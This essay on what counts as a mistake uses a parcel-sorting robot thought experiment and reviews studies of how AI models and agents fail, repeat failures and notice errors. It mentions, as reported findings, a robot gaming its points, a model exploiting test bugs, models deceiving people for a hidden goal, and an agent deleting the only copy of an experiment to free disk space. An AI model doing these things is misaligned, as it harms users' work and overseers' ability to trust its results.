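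The point about frequency counts against the recurrence test in another way. Wittgenstein later says that a pupil can write the series only if he often succeeds, not if he gets it right once in a hundred attempts. We recognise mistakes against a background of success. If the robot misdirected 990 of every 1,000 parcels, we would probably stop saying it kept making mistakes and say instead that it couldn't sort parcels or was doing something else.

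Wittgenstein also mentions two ways for the teacher to respond to the swapped pairs. The teacher may be able to wean the pupil off them, like a bad habit, or can accept the pupil's way of copying and present the usual way as a variation on it. The depot's engineers have the same choice. They could retrain the robot to read the smudged 7 as a 7, or they could let it go on reading "1" and add an instruction to send this customer's 1s to chute 7. If the customer only uses chute 7, every parcel would arrive after the second change, although the robot would still misread every label.

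### Repetition after usable feedback

The strongest revision of the recurrence test drops the claim that only repeated failures are mistakes. It counts a repeated failure as a mistake if the system received feedback about the earlier failure and could have used it to do better this time. This deals with the chatbot that forgets every conversation. It also deals with bad luck, because a robot that already uses the best available chute can't use the feedback to do better. Whether the robot in case 5 meets these conditions depends on how the engineers built it.

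| Version of the robot | Did it receive feedback on Monday? | Could it use the feedback on Tuesday? | Tuesday's misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a point for every parcel that leaves the table | No | No | Only a failure |
| Has scanners in the chutes but keeps no record | Yes | No | Only a failure |
| Has scanners and keeps a record of each smudge and the right chute | Yes | Yes | A mistake |

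The second robot retrieves Monday's parcel and tries other chutes until a scanner accepts it. It uses the feedback for that parcel but retains nothing for the next one, whereas the people around it do retain something. If the workers see the robot retrieving the same customer's parcels every morning, the engineers could add photographs of smudged labels, or somebody could call the customer about the printer. If nobody does either for a few weeks, the depot, not the robot, meets the repaired test. Lee similarly argues that the state may share the blame when an offender commits another crime.

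The third robot is the best candidate for a repeated mistake of its own. But the condition that it "could have used" the feedback is not entirely clear. Suppose that, instead of keeping a record, the robot adjusts its weights slightly after each failure. It starts by giving the smudged label a 30 per cent probability of being a 7 and 70 per cent of being a 1, and each correction raises the probability of a 7 by three percentage points. That probability passes 50 per cent only after the seventh correction, so the robot misreads seven labels and gets the eighth right.

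Were the second to seventh misreadings mistakes? A human sorter would have needed one or perhaps two corrections. But the robot used the feedback each time and learned as fast as its design allowed. Its engineers may have had a good reason to keep the steps small, since a robot that made large adjustments after every odd label would soon misread the normal ones. The robot could not have done better on Tuesday at the learning speed it had, though it could have if we had built it to learn faster. The same difficulty arose with the two-word language model, whose errors were unavoidable only once its designers had chosen that kind of model.

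The repaired test also doesn't specify whose standard the feedback has to serve. Suppose the robot that pushes parcels onto the floor gets a clear signal from a sensor each time one lands there, but the signal doesn't affect its points. It could use the signal to sort the parcels, so by the repaired test it makes a mistake with every parcel after the first. But by the standard of its points, it has no reason to do anything differently. To count these as mistakes, we would need to say that the owner's standard is the one that matters, which is already the view of those who think machines only fall short of our purposes.

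Finally, if what matters is a failure to use feedback, that failure is present before anything recurs. Lee's repeat offender neglected an obligation in the period between the two crimes. If the third robot records Monday's correction but never consults the record, it has gone wrong by Monday evening. If the customer then has the printer repaired overnight and no smudged label reaches the depot again, the robot will never repeat its failure, but it will have the same defect as a robot that misreads another smudged label on Tuesday.

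## What do experiments show about repeated and one-off failures?

To learn whether a failure would recur, we have to give the system the same task again. This is easier with AI models than with people, because researchers can ask a model the same question many times without one attempt influencing the next. Researchers have also tested whether agents repeat failures after a lesson, and whether they notice when they go wrong. Researchers count different things as mistakes in these experiments, so we can't compare the percentages directly.

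### The same wrong answer or a different one

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail in a consistent way or in a different way each time. They used a standard statistical formula that splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is how far a model's average result is from the correct one. Variance is how much its results differ from one another. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model several times on different data, but Hägele and colleagues ran one trained model repeatedly on the same task.

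The formula is easiest to follow for their programming tasks, where automated tests check the model's code. A test scores 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, and the error is the squared distance from 1. If the model passes a test with probability *p*, then

- error = 1 − *p*
- bias² = (1 − *p*)²
- variance = *p*(1 − *p*).

If we run the model twice, bias² is the probability that it fails both times, and variance is the probability that it fails the first time and passes the second. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is total variance divided by total error. For pass-or-fail tests, it is therefore the share of failures that a single retry would fix.

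The label reader that draws its digits at random misreads, on average, 12.5 of 100 labels on Monday and 2.75 of those again on Tuesday. If a correct digit scores 1, its total error is 12.5, its bias² is 2.75 and its variance is 9.75, so its error-incoherence is 9.75/12.5, or 78 per cent. If the same reader always gives the most probable digit, it misreads the same five labels every day and its error-incoherence is zero, so the measure depends on a model's settings as well as the model itself.

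For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues combined the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers in many runs into an average forecast. Bias measures how far this forecast was from the correct answer, and variance measures how far the individual runs were from the forecast. They mainly measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, but got similar results with two other formulas.

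When a model gives several different wrong answers, the scoring method affects how much of its error counts as bias and how much as variance. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. If we score each answer as pass or fail, it failed every time, so all of the error is bias. But a third of the error is variance if we use squared differences in the probability of each date.

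The recurrence test roughly detects bias, since bias produces repeated failures. But Hägele and colleagues judged outputs by whether the answer was correct or the code passed its tests. They did not test whether a model had the information to avoid a failure or could have used feedback.

### Longer reasoning, harder tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. They grouped the questions by how long the models had reasoned about them. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

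Questions that need long reasoning also tend to be harder, which could explain this result. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question that were longer than the model's median with those that were shorter. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were more scattered, so the difficulty of the question can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, because getting stuck may make a model both reason for longer and answer erratically. In fact, when the researchers gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

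The results for larger models are mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (learned numbers), the larger ones were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but more scattered on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster.

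A model can therefore become more "incoherent" while failing less often. Suppose a small model has a total error of 40 (25 bias² and 15 variance) and a larger model has a total error of 15 (5 bias² and 10 variance). Error-incoherence rises from 38 to 67 per cent, although both bias² and variance are lower in the larger model.

Distinguishing bias from variance helps in choosing a repair. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. The sorting robot could likewise deal with occasional misreadings by photographing each label ten times and combining the readings, but this would not help with a smudge that it misreads every time. Averaging also works only if the robot can wait before it acts, because it can't repeat an irreversible action such as shredding a parcel.

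Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because all the models date from 2025 and the tasks had clear targets. They also believed that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification of the reward, and they warn that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

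If we judge the robot that pushes parcels onto the floor for points by whether parcels reach the right chute, its failures are all bias. Better training would only make it push parcels onto the floor more reliably. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited bugs in the tests, which suggests that such loopholes are not rare.

### Objections to the measure

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper and the blog post about it blur the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". By the technical definition, a broken label reader that answers "1" to everything is perfectly coherent.

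Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the definition has this consequence and that parts of the blog post were sloppy, and said the team had revised the post. In the new version, the team states that the measure concerns the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error or the consistency of successful work. Sohl-Dickstein called the link between task length and incoherence extremely robust, but described the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as complex.

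He also wrote that intelligence and incoherence rose together in two of three settings. One was a survey in which some people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The survey measured people's opinions, so it is weak evidence about how often a model changes its answer.

Other critics questioned what we can learn about causes from the results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure that need different repairs. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. For example, a label reader's answers in the depot may vary because it draws digits at random or because the light keeps changing. The variance could be the same in both cases, but a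 better lamp would help only in the second.

In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Kinne (2026) objected to using the paper as a guide for governance. She thinks it overlooks what she calls epistemic drift, in which a model stays consistent and passes its usual checks while its outputs gradually diverge from reality. Kinne founded VeracIQ, a method for detecting such drift, so she has a stake in the question.

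Her claim that the paper measures consistency but not correspondence with reality is only partly right, because the paper measures bias against correct answers. If a model's answers stopped matching reality, a test against up-to-date answers would show higher bias. But her objection applies where nobody has such answers. If the depot renumbers its chutes and the engineers keep using last year's test, the robot will pass it while sending parcels to the wrong places.

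Kinne's medical example is less convincing. She cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US regulator, in which 43 per cent of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Such early recalls may mean that the devices were inadequate from the start, not that they drifted.

Sohl-Dickstein's reply, which came before Kinne's article, does not address drift, but it does address a related worry about models that deceive people in pursuit of a hidden goal. He argued that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want, so its failures would count as bias. This is true if researchers measure the unwanted outcome. A test of science questions would miss that outcome if the model answered them honestly and deceived people about something else.

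### Repeating a failure after a lesson

The models in these experiments kept nothing from one attempt to the next, so their repeated failures don't show that they ignored feedback. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* tested an agent that can retain what it learns from a failure. After failing, the agent examines the record of its attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. It uses these examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged, and stores the adapter in a library. When it later fails a task, it can load an adapter from a similar task and try again.

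The researchers gave the agent 185 tasks it had failed before: 101 general research questions, 44 tasks in a computer terminal, and 40 tasks involving tools such as email and calendars. The agent faced each task three more times, with up to two full attempts each time. For comparison, the same model retried the tasks without storing anything. We can work out the number of tasks from the percentages the paper reports.

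| | Stores nothing | Stores lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first new encounter | 42 | 52 |
| Solved at the first two | 22 | 40 |
| Solved at all three | 18 (9.7%) | 35 (18.9%) |

Storing lessons nearly doubled the number of tasks that the agent solved every time, but 13 of the 17 additional tasks were general research questions. For terminal tasks, the number rose only from 6 to 7. With the lessons, the agent still failed at least once on 150 of the 185 tasks.

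The agent without lessons solved 42 tasks at the first encounter and 18 tasks all three times. If it had the same chance of solving each task, we would expect it to solve only about two all three times. Some of the original 185 failures were therefore probably bad luck on tasks the agent could usually do, while others were on tasks well beyond it. An engineer who saw only those failures could not have told the two kinds apart.

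The researchers counted any failed task as a mistake, whatever the agent knew. But their design comes closer than the Hot Mess experiments to testing whether agents repeat failures after usable feedback, since one agent kept a lesson from the failure. Its later failures may not all have been mistakes in that sense, because the lesson may have been wrong or the task too hard. This part of the study also didn't compare the adapters with written notes, so we can't tell whether notes would have prevented as many repetitions.

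The same work also provides some evidence about when two contexts are alike. The researchers trained 28 adapters on easy research questions and used them on 86 harder ones that the agent had not seen. The share solved rose from 40.7 to 51.2 per cent, or nine more tasks. A second try without adapters raised it only to 43 per cent. Lessons from one task can therefore help with another, but the agent did worse with an unsuitable adapter than with none.

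### How similar are two failures?

In the adapter study, the agent met exactly the same tasks again. *DeepEdu-F*, a framework for an AI tutor, instead looked for similar failures in different tasks and found 115 recurring failures out of 142. Its agent worked through 500 financial problems and added lessons to a written "playbook" as it went.

Software turned the description of each failure and its cause into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. It then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The threshold of 0.8 applies to this score.

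An invented example shows how the result depends on this threshold. Suppose an agent fails four times in the following order.

| Failure | Highest similarity to a later failure |
|---|---|
| Treats 5% as 5 | 0.93 |
| Treats 8% as 8 | 0.84 |
| Forgets to convert months into years | 0.76 |
| Uses the wrong year's revenue | None, because it comes last |

For the same agent behavior, one of the four failures counts as recurring at a similarity threshold of 0.9, two at 0.8, and three at 0.7.

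With 142 failures, even a low rate of accidental matches could produce a high total. If every pair of descriptions had an independent 4 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold, we would expect about 117 of the 142 failures to match a later one, close to the 115 that the developers found. If a slightly stricter threshold halved the chance to 2 per cent, we would expect only about 95. The descriptions all concerned financial problems, so some may have scored as similar because they used the same vocabulary.

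However, accidental matches can't explain why 17 of the failures resembled at least 20 later ones. If each pair had a 4 per cent chance of matching by accident, even the first failure would match only about six later ones on average, and 20 matches would be extremely unlikely. Some failures apparently did belong to large groups of similar failures, unless their descriptions were so vague that they resembled nearly everything.

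This study measures similar failures after an opportunity to learn, but that opportunity may have been a poor one. In a separate run on another financial task, the developers let the playbook grow to 919 entries. The agent's accuracy peaked at about 57 per cent after 150 training steps and fell to 7 per cent by step 1,000. Most of its final responses did not contain an answer in the required form. An agent can therefore do worse because it keeps a record of its corrections. To address this, the developers let the agent revise and delete entries and consult earlier confirmed failures, which raised accuracy on the original kind of problem from 70.0 to 80.5 per cent.

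### Noticing the first wrong step

An agent's final result doesn't show where it went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined complete records of agents doing software engineering, computer tasks and scientific analysis. Their breakdown by task type adds up to 2,518 runs, although their introduction gives 2,620.

They counted a step as a mistake if it met three conditions:

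1. The agent made a decision that changed something, and did not merely look at its surroundings.
2. The decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, not just in hindsight.
3. It led away from any path that could still solve the task.

Two people independently marked the first such step in each run. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

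This definition is the closest of those in these studies to the ordinary idea that the agent should have known better. The robot that sensibly tries the new chute and loses a parcel has not made a mistake, because of the second condition. An agent can also make a mistake under this definition and still succeed, if a later step makes up for it. But the standard is not the agent's own, because people still supply the task and judge what the evidence supported.

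After their first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5 per cent of runs. In 38.5 per cent, they never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that did notice had usually seen an error message, and they caught the mistake without such help in only about one run in seven. Bickhard holds that an error is the agent's own only if the agent notices it. By that standard, few of these first mistakes would qualify without help from the environment.

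These averages hide a large difference between tasks.

| | Software engineering | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent notice its first mistake? | Missed it in 76% of cases | Usually noticed |
| Did it still solve the task? | In 72% of cases | In 19% of cases |

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test can guide a software agent towards a correct program even if the agent never detects its original mistake. An agent working in a terminal may detect a mistake but have no good way to check a fix. Detecting and correcting mistakes are therefore separate abilities, which an observer who saw only the final result would confuse.

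The findings about noticing are somewhat uncertain because language models judged whether an agent had noticed by reading its written reasoning, which may leave things out. Rahman and colleagues describe the results on noticing and recovery as directional because they rest on smaller samples. The figures above also don't describe the roughly 43 per cent of failed runs that went wrong gradually, without a single decisive mistake.

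The records also include one-off failures that later success could not repair. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then completed its assigned task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Counting only repeated failures or failed tasks would miss this deletion. A safety check found 65 unsafe actions across the runs, about three-quarters of them irreversible.

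### One wrong step after another

A step is more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. In software engineering, Rahman and colleagues found that 40.4 per cent of steps after a wrong step were wrong, compared with 3.0 per cent after a correct one. For computer tasks, the figures were 58.1 and 5.3 per cent.

One explanation is that a single error can cause many others. Suppose the sorting robot misreads the sign on a trolley and concludes that all 50 parcels on it belong in chute 1. It may then put every parcel in chute 1, as that conclusion requires, and all 50 will go to the wrong place. A log would show 50 similar failures, but there was only one misreading. Under the recurrence test, 49 of the failures would count as mistakes, but the misreading that caused them would not.

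But wrong steps would also cluster if some tasks were harder than others. Suppose nine runs in ten involve an easy task, on which each step has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and one run in ten involves a hard task, on which the chance is 50 per cent. Even if no step affects any other, a step will be wrong about 37 per cent of the time after a wrong step and less than 5 per cent after a correct one. These invented figures are not far from the real ones, so the real ones alone are not enough to show that one error causes the next.

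Rahman and colleagues found some further evidence that errors spread. They asked language models to judge whether each wrong step was a new fault or a consequence of an earlier one. New faults made up 58 per cent of the wrong steps in the first third of a run and 39 per cent in the last third. Invalid commands and repeated actions were usually consequences, while reasoning faults were more often new. Two judging models agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.64. A better test would insert errors into an agent's record and leave the task unchanged. In Gumaan's experiments with small models, the record of a failed action did make the agent more likely to repeat it.

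An agent can also stop making wrong steps without undoing the effects of earlier ones. In 84 per cent of the failed runs in software engineering and computer tasks, the final step looked correct on its own. The robot may put the last parcel from the trolley in the right chute, but the earlier parcels will still be in the wrong one.

### People and models in unfamiliar games

People also fail repeatedly. Two agents with the same score can fail in different ways. One label reader may confuse 7s with 1s while another fails only in bright sunlight, though both are right 95 per cent of the time. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that accuracy alone can therefore mislead people about how similar two agents are. It proposes a classification of errors for any artificial or biological agent and suggests the type of error could help people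 choose a repair. It also warns that comparing errors without looking at the rest of an agent's behaviour gives only a partial picture.

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) compared 144 successful games by 64 people with 119 successful games by language models. The games came from ARC-AGI-3, a collection that provides no instructions, so players had to discover both the rules and the goal. The researchers asked the people to say what they were thinking as they played. The models ran inside software that helped them remember and plan.

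The researchers separated three kinds of error. A player had a wrong belief if they accepted a rule the game did not follow, but merely considering a false hypothesis did not count. A plan failed if it didn't achieve its stated aim. An execution error occurred when the player's input differed from what they intended, as when someone clicked just outside a button. Execution errors correspond closely to Norman's slips.

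| | People: errors | Corrected | Models: errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs | 15 | 11 | 593 | 451 |
| Failed plans | 1,002 | 916 | 822 | 728 |
| Execution errors | 136 | 134 | 7 | 6 |

People and models had almost the same number of failed plans, about seven per game. The models had about five wrong beliefs per game, while people had one in every ten games. This does not show that people understood the games better. Liu and colleagues point out that the models wrote down explicit claims, which are easy to check, whereas people don't say everything they think. People also said more often that they didn't understand a rule, which doesn't count as a wrong belief.

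The correction rates are high partly because the researchers included only games that players eventually won, so the players must have overcome any error that was keeping them from winning. Many of the failed plans were also probably reasonable experiments. One participant tried to position an orange object before moving a yellow one, then discovered that moving the yellow object also moved the orange one. The participant could not have known about the connection beforehand, so the failed plan would probably not count as a mistake by the standard that Rahman and colleagues used.

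Liu and colleagues also recorded cases in which a model recognised a rule correctly and later abandoned it. With the benchmark's standard interface, which let the model carry notes forward, GPT-6 Astra did this with 55 of the 221 rules examined. With an interface that preserved more of its reasoning, it did so with 4 of 132. The records from the second interface contained less evidence about what the model had understood, so the real difference may be smaller. But it is at least plausible that some of these lapses happened because the standard interface preserved too little of the model's reasoning, rather than because the model couldn't learn the rules.
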